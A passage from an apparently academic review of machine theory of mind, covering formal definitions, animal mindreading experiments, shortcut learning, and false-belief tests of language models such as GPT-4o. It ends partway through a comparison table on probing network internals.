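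The algorithm infers goals and has no variable for a false belief. In the two-box room, an observer of this kind that knew the object was on the right would feed that fact into the network when predicting the robot's actions. If the robot then went left, the observer would wrongly conclude that the robot wanted to stay away from the object, because the goal is the only mental state it can revise.

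### Cuzzolin's mapping

Cuzzolin's definition favours none of these techniques. With $\mathcal A$ for the possible agents and $\mathcal E$ for the possible environments, machine theory of mind is the problem of learning a mapping

$$f: \mathcal A \times \mathcal E \to \mathcal M, \qquad (a, e) \mapsto m$$

where each model $m$ is itself a mapping

$$m: \mathcal E \to \mathcal O, \qquad e \mapsto o$$

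from the environment as the observer perceives it to a collection $o$ of "insights" about the agent. A second version makes $f$ a mapping from classes of agents to models, so that the observer can have one model for strangers and another for a close friend, and lets $f$ change over time.

A pure behaviour predictor, such as the tracking observer with the behaviour rule, fits this definition. Its $m$ takes in what has happened in the room and returns one insight, the robot's most likely next decision. Since the definition sets no standard of correctness, it also includes a learned version of the reality observer. If the environment $e$ contained only the present scene, a model couldn't follow the robot's belief, because both boxes are closed when the robot returns and the room looks the same whether or not anyone has moved the object. Cuzzolin allows for this by letting $e$ include the environment's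 history.

This permissiveness conflicts with the reasons given for the definition. Cuzzolin contrasts theory of mind with systems that predict trajectories but cannot explain the reasoning behind them. Eight principles accompany the definition, and some would exclude the behaviour rule. One is that the system should produce many outputs of different kinds, and another is that it should combine simulating the target with testing hypotheses about the target's mental states. A third is that the observer should seek new evidence when its hypotheses conflict, as a person might ask a friend who is tapping on the table whether he is bored or worried. These principles describe features that a good system should have, but a system can meet the formal definition without them. For the definition to require mentalizing, it would have to specify that $o$ includes a belief or goal and that the predicted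 action depends on it.

### Beliefs from a history of access

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, start from the belief instead. They define mentalizing as inferring what a target believes from what it has encountered, in what order, from whom, and with what credibility. The observer builds a temporary graph of the target's situation:

$$W = \langle A, O, E, \text{BLS}, \text{obs}, \text{cred} \rangle$$

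$A$ is a set of agents and $O$ is a set of states of affairs, which may be real or only believed. $E$ contains the links between them, each with a type such as belief, trust or desire. BLS ("belief-like state") gives each link a type and a strength. The other two functions record how clearly the observer can see a relationship and how reliable that relationship has proved in earlier inferences. Each agent has an access history $H$, an estimate of how deeply it can reason about others, and a time stamp.

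In the two-box room, the robot's $H$ includes the object going into the left box but not the move. The observer therefore draws a belief link from the robot to the state "object on the left". Gurney and Marsella define this as a false belief because that state isn't the actual one. If the robot had never come across the object, there would be no link. They call this an absent belief and argue that Bayesian models can't represent it. Such a model would probably give the two boxes equal probability, which would represent the robot as undecided rather than as having no belief.

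In Gurney and Marsella's main example, which concerns testimony, Sam reads "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn after a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn. An observer that relies on the last thing Sam saw will conclude that she expects chocolate. The two-box equivalent is a trusted colleague who radios the robot to say that the object is now on the right. The tracking observer, which considers only what the robot has seen, still predicts the left box, while an observer that follows Gurney and Marsella's definition predicts the right one. They argue that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as inputs and don't derive them. This claim is too strong for Baker and colleagues' model, in which a student's beliefs change with what he can see from where he stands, but it is fair about testimony and trust.

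To choose between candidate graphs, the observer gives each a fit score $f_j$ between 0 and 1 for how well it accounts for the target's behaviour, and adds up its confidence as it goes:

$$C_\ell = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\ell}(1 - f_j)$$

It stops when $C_\ell$ passes a threshold, or when it has tried as many candidates as its sophistication allows, and returns the one that fits best. If confidence stays too low, it rejects them all and lowers the credibility of the links that led to them. In this way, someone convinced that Sam expects pickles would become less sure of it.

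Gurney and Marsella leave open how to compute the fit score, which is much of the difficulty. To score "the robot believes the object is on the left" against a trip to the left, the observer must know what a robot with that belief would do, which is what a planning model provides. They describe action prediction as a later step that uses their output, but scoring already seems to require it. The confidence figure $C$ can also be high when the observer has no grounds for choosing between candidates. If two incompatible candidates each fit at 0.9, for example, $C$ rises to 0.99. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge this, and say that high confidence means the behaviour is intelligible, not that the returned candidate is the only correct one. Their program shows that their definitions can work together, which is a weaker result than a fit to human judgments.

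### One action, many minds

Incompatible candidates that fit equally well are the normal case. The calculation that raised "it did not see" to 90% assumed that the robot wanted the object. Suppose the observer also thinks it equally likely that the robot is trying to avoid the object, and sees it go left while the object is on the right:

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of going left | After |
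|---|---|---|---|
| did not see the move, wants the object | 25% | 0.9 | 45% |
| saw the move, avoids the object | 25% | 0.9 | 45% |
| saw the move, wants the object | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |
| did not see the move, avoids the object | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |

The probability that the robot missed the move is still 50%. The observer has learned something about how the robot's belief and goal are related, but nothing about either by itself. Watching more trips wouldn't help if the robot has the same goal each time and either always or never sees the moves, because a robot that has a rear camera and dislikes the object behaves exactly like one that has no rear camera and wants it.

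An observer that only needs to act well may not need to distinguish between models of a robot that predict the same behaviour. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence*, save computation by grouping such models, since the observer's best action is the same for all of them. But an observer that has to explain the robot's behaviour or correct the robot's beliefs can't treat these models as equivalent.

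Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a target by a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and may be irrational. An explanation of policy $\pi$ is any pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Every policy has at least three absurd explanations. The target may be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what it does. It may want nothing and have a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. Or it may be perfectly anti-rational, always doing what it wants least. The noisy choice rule illustrates the last explanation, because its probabilities depend only on the product $\beta U$, so reversing the sign of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves them unchanged.

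Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and showed that the absurd pairs are within a small constant of the simplest pair, because each can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code. A sensible account of a person, with real preferences and a list of biases, may well be longer. They also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the target would do in situations that never arise, so more data can't help.

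An assumption about the planner can help when combined with a well-chosen experiment. Suppose the observer assumes that the robot is noisily rational with a positive $\beta$, that it believes what it sees, and that it wants either to get the object or to avoid it. Someone puts the object in a box in plain view of the robot, and the robot goes to that box. Because the robot's belief is not in doubt, this trip is evidence about its goal, and the probability that it wants the object rises from 50% to 90%. With that as the new prior, if the robot later goes left after a move it may not have seen, the probability that it missed the move is 82%. After two trips in plain view, the figure would be 89%. The experiment works only under these assumptions, because an anti-rational robot that wants to avoid the object would also have gone to the box.

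### Targets that make mistakes

Models that assume noisy rationality describe some of real targets' mistakes poorly, because they treat mistakes as random slips. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who locks himself out of his house. A choice rule with random noise treats this as an unlucky action, when in fact he failed to think ahead.

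The observer's model of the target allows for mistakes in goals, plans and actions. The target may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, then plans again. It sometimes performs an action it didn't intend. The observer infers the original goal by Bayes' rule, using an approximation because the exact sum is too large to compute.

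In the first experiment, people watched an agent in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and single-use keys. In one scene, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors blocking the red gem and gets stuck at the second. People identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could tell that the agent would never reach it. The model of Alanqary and colleagues did the same. The standard noisy-choice model's inferences instead shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across 16 scenes, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with those of 18 people.

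In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people took it to mean "pear". The noisy-choice model rated words like "reap" as more likely because they take fewer moves to reach from there. The new model's correlation with the judgments of 27 people was 0.86, though simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of scene, including slips of action in the maze. People could also infer the agent's goal without being able to describe its mistake. In the block task, they noticed 70% of the mistakes but correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

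Alanqary and colleagues avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by fixing the possible goals and the kinds of mistake in advance. They also assume that the target and observer share a picture of the environment, so the target has no false beliefs. An agent that wrongly thought the second door was unlocked would have walked into the same trap, but their model would classify this as poor planning.

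### When does attributing a mind help prediction?

If several minds fit the same behaviour, and a behaviour rule may fit it too, an observer interested only in prediction needs a reason to attribute mental states at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, let the data decide. A "device" description of a system maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description says what the system is trying to achieve and derives its outputs from that. They average over many descriptions of each kind and compare the two averages by Bayes' rule:

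$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{w_A P_A(h)}{w_A P_A(h) + w_D P_D(h)}$$

Here $P_A(h)$ and $P_D(h)$ are the probabilities that the two kinds of description assign to the observed behaviour $h$, and $w_A$ and $w_D$ are their prior weights. Orseau and colleagues applied this method to the paths of an object in a small grid world. The method is a formal counterpart of Dennett's choice between stances, and it could provide the independent test of agency that the accuracy definition needs to exclude falling stones.

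Suppose the robot makes ten trips in ten unfamiliar rooms, and on nine of them it goes to the box where it believes the object is. An agent description that assigns a 90% chance to this choice on each trip gives the record a probability of $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039. A device description with a separate entry for each room has no data yet for these rooms, so it gives each trip a probability of one half, or about 0.001 for all ten. With equal priors, the probability that the robot is an agent is 97.5%. But if the devices include the rule "go back to the box where you last saw the object", and the observer gives that rule the same prior as the agent description, the probability falls to 50%. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative because the result depends, as it does here, on which rules the observer counts as simple.

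### Predicting people as scripts

Jha and colleagues think that in much of everyday life the simple rule wins. To predict someone at a crossing, one needs only a "crosswalk script" and no theory about where the person is going. Their program-writing system, ROTE, was more accurate than a language model asked directly for the next actions, and than AutoToM, which uses language models for inverse planning. These are the best scores of each method across three language models:

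| What the methods predicted | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| scripted agents, about ten steps | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| people acting out scripts, about ten steps | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| language-model agents doing chores, next step | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The last column is weak evidence about inverse planning in general. AutoToM scored exactly zero on all three tasks with two of the three language models, which suggests that the system failed to produce usable answers. With the third, it scored 15.6% and 5.0%, about what uniform guessing would give with 6 and 19 actions. Baker and colleagues' hand-built planner might have done much better, though someone would have had to write the list of goals.

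A comparison with human observers is more informative. Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to predict the next five actions of people playing the scripts, and ROTE was about as accurate as they were on the next step. ROTE did better on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", while people did better on goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, where one would expect attributing goals to help. However, people also did better on the routine "patrol the grid clockwise", so the pattern isn't clean. They had also seen three extra examples of each target's behaviour.

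Jha and colleagues suggest that ROTE may be inferring beliefs. If beliefs are dispositions to act, working out a target's internal decision states amounts to inferring its beliefs. A program for the two-box robot could store where the robot last saw the object and combine that with a separate instruction to fetch or avoid it. Such a program would meet several of the conditions for representing a belief. But a program with the single line "return to the last box" would fit the robot's trips equally well, and ROTE favours short programs.

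### Building beliefs and desires into the network

Doering and colleagues took the opposite approach and required their network to use estimated mental states in its predictions. In their simulation, each pedestrian chooses an activity, such as getting food, and then chooses where to do it from the places the pedestrian believes are open. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only the current path and the estimated preferences and beliefs.

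They tested the network on patterns of false belief that had not occurred in training, against several networks without this structure:

| Predictor | Known pedestrians, half / whole route | New pedestrians, half / whole route |
|---|---|---|
| past visits only | 13.3% / 13.3% | 14.2% / 14.2% |
| current path only | 25.8% / 42.5% | 27.5% / 43.8% |
| path and past trips | 26.3% / 41.3% | 28.3% / 41.5% |
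| the same, trained on mental-state labels as well | 28.5% / 43.6% | 28.8% / 44.9% |
| prediction through estimated beliefs and preferences | 34.4% / 51.9% | 38.0% / 55.9% |
| Bayesian observer | 34.0% / 94.4% | 39.8% / 94.2% |

The fourth row is the important comparison because that network learned from the same labels but didn't have to use them when predicting. Requiring predictions to go through the mental states added 8 points for known pedestrians and 11 for new ones when the whole route was visible. This is the clearest evidence here that explicit mental states can improve prediction in unfamiliar situations. But most of the gain probably comes from the preferences, since removing the belief estimates lowered the network's performance by less than a point in the earlier comparison.

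The structure also let Doering and colleagues change an estimate and see what the network then predicted. When they replaced a known pedestrian's estimated preferences with a liking for one activity, the predicted probability of places for that activity rose by about 34 percentage points on average. When they marked the pedestrian's destination as closed in the belief estimate, the destination's predicted probability fell by only 1.5 points for known pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have dropped to zero, because simulated pedestrians never head for a place they believe to be closed.

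A stricter test compared the network's new prediction with the new destination of a simulated pedestrian given the edited preferences or beliefs. When false beliefs were common, the two matched in 18% to 22% of cases after a change of preferences, and in 6% to 8% after a change of beliefs. Picking one of the 24 places at random would match about 4% of the time.

Doering and colleagues write that any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many mental states, and that their network learned which ones to report because the simulator supplied the answers. They don't claim that beliefs and preferences can be identified from behaviour alone. For real pedestrians, they propose indirect evidence, such as people changing their route only after a closure is announced. This would be the same kind of experiment as the one that separated the two robots, because the announcement would change people's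 beliefs but presumably not their preferences.

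## Whether behavioural tests can reveal mentalizing

Suppose an observer predicts that a pedestrian walking to a café will change route after hearing an announcement that it has closed. The observer may have attributed a new belief to the pedestrian, or it may be following the rule that people stop walking to a place once they hear that it has closed. Psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about whether any experiment could distinguish these two explanations. According to Heyes (2015), some 35 years of research had brought no consensus on whether any animal attributes any mental state.

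### The logical problem

Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn developed the main sceptical argument, which the philosopher Robert Lurz calls the logical problem. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can observe another individual's mental states, so an observer that attributes one must rely on observable cues, such as where the target was looking.
2. To predict an action, the observer must then link the mental state to that action.
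3. A different observer could link the same cues directly to the same action, without attributing anything.
4. Both observers make the same prediction whenever those cues are present, so a correct prediction can't show which kind of observer made it.

For example, a woman may predict that her dog will run after a bone because she thinks the dog sees it. She thinks so because the dog's eyes are open and nothing stands between them and the bone. Someone who knew only that dogs in this position usually run after bones would make the same prediction. In a passage quoted in *Nonhuman Mindreading*, Lurz calls this second kind of explanation the "complementary" behaviour-reading hypothesis, and holds that every mindreading hypothesis has one. According to a review of his book *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks experimenters need to exclude only this rival, not every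 conceivable behaviour rule.

The argument also has a formal version. Suppose that a mentalizing observer uses the cues $c$ to estimate the probability of each mental state $s$, and then the probability of each action $a$:

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_s P(a \mid s, c)\,P(s \mid c)$$

The left-hand side depends only on the cues. An observer that stored those probabilities directly would make identical forecasts in every situation, so even an infinitely long test couldn't distinguish the two observers.

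A sceptic can explain success on a finite test without finding a rule. If the test has $n$ situations, a lookup table with $n$ rows can get a perfect score by listing the right prediction for each one. The table is a weaker explanation than the complementary rule, because it gives no prediction for situation $n+1$.

Halina replies in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2022) that this is a general sceptical problem, the theoretician's dilemma. Any theory that uses something unobservable to connect observations seems replaceable by a direct connection between them. Physicists could in principle restate everything they explain with electrons as links between instrument readings, but they don't take this as a reason to doubt that electrons exist. Halina concludes that psychologists can have evidence of mindreading without first solving the problem.

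The comparison with physics is limited. Physics without electrons would be the same theory rewritten, but an animal really could follow behaviour rules, as people often do. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, also argues that the animal experiments severely test mindreading but not its rivals. This seems right about any rule that a sceptic writes after seeing the results, since such a rule is bound to fit them.

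### When a hidden state saves links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed that a mental state can work as an "intervening variable", which collects many cues on one side and leads to many responses on the other. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, summarises the argument. Whiten accepts that some behaviourist explanation is available at every level, but thinks that the mentalist one becomes more economical as the network of cues and responses grows. Borg's count of links makes the same point. If there are $n$ cues and $m$ responses, separate rules need $n \times m$ links and a hidden state needs $n + m$:

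| Cues | Responses | Links with separate rules | Links with one hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

The top rows show why sceptics can also appeal to simplicity. *Snipping or Editing?* explains that in Povinelli and Vonk's hypothesis, a chimpanzee forms a belief about another's behaviour and acts on it, whereas the mindreading account adds a belief about the other's mind in between. If an experiment involves only one response, Povinelli and Vonk's account needs fewer links, however many cues there are. Whiten's argument applies only when an observer uses the same information in several ways.

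But the more economical arrangement isn't necessarily the one in an animal's head, since evolution or training may have left the animal with the wasteful one. Clatterbuck similarly argues in *Using causal models to think about mindreading* that model selection, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, helps to explain the advantage of intervening variables but gives no method of testing for them.

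Teaching the observer a new cue would be one way to test whether it uses one hidden state or separate rules. Suppose an observer of the robot in the two-box room learns, only from trips on which the robot fetches the object, that a green light means the robot's rear camera is on. An experimenter then asks four other questions with two possible answers each, such as which box the robot will guard and where it will send a second robot. An observer with separate rules has learned nothing about these questions, so it has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing all four correctly. An observer with one hidden state can apply the link it has already learned between the light and that state. If it is right 90% of the time on each question, it will get all four right about 66% of the time. Four correct answers would therefore favour the hidden state by about ten to one.

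They wouldn't show that the hidden state represents a belief. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls Whiten's proposal the closest thing to a criterion both sides could accept. But a contributor to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* objects that registration, Butterfill and Apperly's simpler stand-in for belief, is an intervening variable too, and an observer could track it from observable cues. A variable for "the last box in which the robot saw the object" would likewise connect many cues to many responses, but it describes a past event rather than a belief.

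### Goggles and barriers

In 1998 Heyes proposed an experiment that became known as the goggles test. A subject learns from its own experience whether it can see through a new object, such as a pair of goggles, and then has to predict the behaviour of someone else wearing them. Transparent and opaque goggles look the same from outside, so nothing visible in the wearer's behaviour shows whether they can see.

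In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave a version of this test to 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. An experimenter brought each ape a white cloth barrier and spent about five minutes holding food and other objects beside and then behind it. The cloth was a mesh that 24 of the apes could see through from close up, while the other 23 were given an opaque cloth. The two barriers looked identical from a distance.

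The next day, after a brief reminder, the apes watched a video while a device tracked their eyes. In the video, a man watches an ape-like character called Kong hide an object in one of two boxes. The man then goes behind the barrier, and Kong moves the object to the other box before taking it out and leaving with it. The man returns and reaches between the two boxes for six seconds. If an ape thinks the man saw nothing from behind the barrier, it should expect him to search the box where he last saw the object, but if it thinks he saw everything, it has no reason to expect him to search either box.

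Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the original box than at the other ($p = 0.019$). Apes that had seen through it showed no significant preference ($p = 0.42$), and the two groups differed significantly ($p = 0.033$). Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the six seconds, and the groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues note that looking time has been the more consistent measure in similar studies, but a difference among 30 animals on one of two measures is modest evidence.

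Results from other versions of the test are mixed. Chimpanzees failed when they had to beg for food or follow a person's gaze, but passed when competing for food. Eighteen-month-old children passed a version with blindfolds. Dogs failed a similar test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

Both groups of apes watched the same video, so the simple rule that agents search where they last saw an object can't explain the difference. Sceptics can explain it with a longer rule, in which an ape may learn only that the barrier blocks lines of sight and then apply what it already knows about how agents behave when their view is blocked. Kano and colleagues reply that such an ape would still have learned how the barrier affects its own seeing and applied this to somebody else. They concede that further tests are needed, but cite a mirror experiment by Lurz and others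 as evidence that chimpanzees distinguish seeing from a direct line of gaze. Tracking registration would also be enough to pass, because the man last encountered the object in the original box. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the short behaviour rule than it is for the claim that apes attribute beliefs.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

Experimenters can make sure that an ape has never encountered a particular barrier. Making sure that a test is new to a trained network is much harder, because the network's training data may contain the rule that connects the cues to the answer.

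Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, describe the problem as one of "shortcuts", simple decision rules that score well without the process researchers intended. For example, a network that seems to recognise objects in photographs may have learned to recognise their backgrounds instead. Reinforcement learning in a simulated world trains an agent only to earn rewards. If the agent can earn them without representing other minds, nothing in its training requires it to represent them.

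Aru and colleagues' main example is a simulation of an experiment with chimpanzees. A subordinate agent should take food only when a dominant agent can't see it. After training, the subordinate agent does this, as if it had taken the dominant agent's point of view. But whether the dominant agent can see the food depends on where that agent is and which way it faces, and the subordinate agent can combine this information without representing what anyone sees. Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for other tasks too. In simulated false-belief tests of the kind that ToMnet passed, a network might use the distances between objects. In repeated games, an agent can often do well by copying its opponent's previous move.

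Aru and colleagues don't claim that the agents in these studies used shortcuts, so their list shows only that rival explanations exist. Some of these explanations are easier to test than a complementary behaviour rule. For example, if the subordinate agent considers only distance and direction, it will wrongly avoid food behind a wall. This test would work only if the agent had trained without walls, because a network that has encountered them can learn to take them into account. Chen and colleagues' robot-watching network may have done this with obstacles.

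A trained predictor can also match people's behaviour in games that seem to require reasoning about an opponent. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a model that learned from records of people playing Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, and did about as well as a model that reasoned explicitly about the other player. Maia, a chess program that learned from human games, correctly predicts a person's next move in about half of the positions with several sensible options. Neither has an explicit model of anyone's mind. Training could still have produced something similar inside them, but we can't tell from their scores whether it did.

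Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many different tasks, where a shortcut suited to one task is less likely to work in the others. They also recommend looking inside the networks.

### Sam and the transparent bag

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the text they learn from includes false-belief stories and discussions of the right answers. Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this by having an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. He reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children. In one story, a simpler version of Gurney and Marsella's popcorn example, Sam can't see inside the bag and has only the label "chocolate" to judge by. Several models correctly predicted that she would believe the label.

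In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled as chocolate, but the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. Models that had passed the original version still said she would believe the bag contained chocolate. This suggests that they had learned to connect a misleading label with a false belief, regardless of what the person in the story could see.

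Ullman later urged caution about failures of this kind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that people also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. A model might fail because it doesn't apply what it knows about transparent plastic, which is a failure of physical reasoning. The wording can also mislead. If a story adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned this and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

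These results concern models up to GPT-4, and later work makes the failures look less fundamental. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of the errors on Ullman's stories are resolved by stating what the changes imply about the world. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, stronger commercial models now score at or sometimes above the human average on standardised tests, though it is still unclear whether their abilities generalise.

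A newer model that passes Ullman's stories may have learned to reason better about other people, or its developer may have trained it on those stories. Hu and colleagues call the second case "training away" and compare it to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever the program gets a problem wrong, someone adds the correct answer to the table. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. A table for every pair of two-digit numbers would need 8,100 rows, while one for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about $8 \times 10^{19}$. To limit the problem, Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models, which don't change after a test appears.

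### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from asking two different questions. The first is whether a model gives the same answers as people when asked which mental state led to an action. The second is whether it works out those answers in the same way. If $A$ is the action and $M$ the mental state, the first question is whether the model's $M$ matches people's, and the second is whether its function $f: A \to M$ matches theirs.

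The mirror test illustrates the difference between matching a behaviour and matching the process behind it. In the test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing from its success about how people recognise themselves.

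They think most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns matching answers, while most of the evidence against it concerns computation, so both could be correct. They also think researchers should aim to test computation, and they give the AGENT benchmark as an example of how to start. A system might learn from scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which an agent can go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it. The principle is the same, but a memorised rule about bridges won't help.

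Similarity to people is a poor criterion for mentalizing. A system could mentalize, representing beliefs and goals as causes of action, but combine them in a way that no person would. It would then fail a test of whether it computes as people do. Conversely, if people sometimes use behaviour rules, a system could match their computation without representing any mental state.

### A causal model, human-like or not

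In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define theory of mind as a causal model, as Ho and colleagues do, and expect an observer to use the same model to predict actions and to explain them. They do not use people as the standard in their main tests. In an earlier version, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025), they say they are looking for such a model "human-like or not". They test for three properties. A coherent model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. An abstract model works the same way across different subjects. A consistent model gives explanations that fit its own predictions.

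Muchovej and colleagues tested one language model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. In their first set of stories, ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character may be wrong about the contents, and likes at least one of the fruits. Nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents make 243 stories. The researchers gave GPT-4o each story, asked which container the character would open, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket".

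The coherence test compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a simple rational model and with versions of that model that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o agreed best with the full model. High agreement is easy to reach, however, because the character should walk to the basket only if the box seems to hold nothing but disliked fruit and the basket seems better, which is true of 4 in 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. An observer that always said "box" would therefore agree with the rational model about 85% of the time. GPT-4o agreed more with the full model than with this constant answer.

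To test abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues used a second set of stories, MovieWorld, in which a character at a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or a mix of the two. Every ContainerWorld story has a MovieWorld counterpart in which waiting replaces walking. They also asked GPT-4o to infer the character's desires, beliefs or both from an action. If GPT-4o used one abstract model, its answers in the two worlds should have been almost perfectly correlated.

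For consistency, they calculated by Bayes' rule which mental states GPT-4o's own predictions implied, and compared these with the mental states it inferred when asked directly. They also tried a more lenient check, which fed each inferred mental state back into GPT-4o's predictions to see whether it led to the action in the story. The correlations between worlds in this table come from the 2026 paper, and the MovieWorld figures from the 2025 version:

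| What GPT-4o had to give | Correlation between the two worlds | Correlation with its own inverted predictions (MovieWorld) | Inference leads back to the action (MovieWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| action | 0.48 | – | – |
| desires | 0.18 | 0.57 | 83.5% |
| beliefs | 0.78 | 0.03 | 81.1% |
| desires and beliefs together | 0.39 | 0.13 | 88.9% |

Beliefs carried over best between the two worlds but had almost no relation to GPT-4o's own predictions. Desires carried over less well but were more closely related to those predictions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

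The evidence for inconsistency is weaker than they suggest. They expected near-perfect results on the lenient check too, but some of their questions have no good answer. If a character likes both kinds of film and still waits for the later one, no belief about the films would make the rational model predict this. Judged by its own predictions, even that model could pass at most 5 in 6 belief questions (83%) and 13 in 18 desire questions (72%). GPT-4o's 81.1% for beliefs is close to the maximum. Its 83.5% for desires is above the rational model's maximum, which is possible because GPT-4o's predictions differ from that model's. Every question about desires and beliefs together has a possible answer, so GPT-4o's 88.9% on those questions does show some inconsistency. The Bayesian comparison is stricter, but the formula in the 2025 version in effect treats all desires as equally likely beforehand.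 An observer that expected most people to like most films could be perfectly consistent and still do badly on this comparison.

The two worlds may also differ more than Muchovej and colleagues intended. A character who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but a viewer who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in a mixed film. A good mentalizer might therefore expect the viewer to wait for a pure action film. The prompts in the 2025 version also use "would" for a character's choice of container but "should" for his choice of screening. These differences could explain some of the gap in results between the worlds, and testing people on both sets of questions would have shown how much.

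The answer format also prevented GPT-4o from reasoning before it answered, and such reasoning had helped it greatly with SimpleToM's stories about what people know. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to give similar results, but acknowledge that they tested only one and that later models could differ. Because GPT-4o is now an old model, their method is more useful today than their conclusion.

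### Making the rival rule expensive

Passing all these tests wouldn't have proved that GPT-4o mentalizes. Each of the two worlds has 243 questions about actions and 234 about mental states, so a lookup table with 954 rows could give coherent, abstract and consistent answers to all of them.

The table grows quickly when the experimenter adds new kinds of fruit. With a third kind, ContainerWorld would have 16,807 questions about actions instead of 243, and with a fourth it would have 759,375. A causal model would need only one more preference for each new fruit. Explaining an observer's success by a table requires supposing that somebody or some training process filled in all these rows so that they agree with one another. An observer with a causal model would give consistent answers automatically.

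A sceptic can replace the table with a short rule, for example that people go to the nearest container they believe holds a fruit they like. This rule refers to a belief and a desire, but in these stories it does not have to infer them, because each action question states what the character believes and likes. If the rule also has to infer beliefs from what the character has seen, explain actions as well as predict them, and work for films as well as fruit, it has much the same structure as a causal model of minds. The observer would then count as mentalizing on Dennett's view, but a realist such as Fodor would still want evidence from the observer's internal activity.

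Behavioural tests therefore can't prove mentalizing, but they can make rival explanations less plausible. The most useful tests require an observer to apply what it learned in one setting to another, or to give answers that are consistent with each other. Such a test provides stronger evidence if the sceptic has to state the rival rule before seeing the results, because the rule's predictions can then turn out to be wrong. It also provides stronger evidence if the setting is new to the observer. Kano and colleagues could ensure this by choosing an unfamiliar cloth, but for a commercial language model, often only the developer can check whether a setting is new.

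## What the inside of a trained system can show

Researchers who can record and alter the activity inside a network can collect three grades of evidence about whether it represents a target's belief.

The weakest evidence that a network represents another agent's belief comes from decoding, in which a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, to read the belief from the network's internal activity. Intervention provides stronger evidence, because the researcher changes that activity and checks whether the network's prediction changes accordingly. In tracing, the researcher works out the steps that lead from the network's input to its answer and tests each step by intervening on it.

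Suppose the observers in the two-box room are networks. The coin-tosser ignores the room, so no probe could read the robot's belief from its activity. A probe might succeed on the reality observer, which always names the box that holds the object but watched the robot and may still hold a record of what the robot saw. Changing that record would not affect the reality observer's answer, but changing the corresponding record in the tracking observer would change its answer. This would happen whether the record leads directly to a box, as in a behaviour rule, or acts as a belief that combines with a separate goal. Only tracing how the record leads to the answer could distinguish these two cases.

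| Finding | Coin-tosser | Reality observer | Tracking observer, behaviour rule | Tracking observer, belief and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
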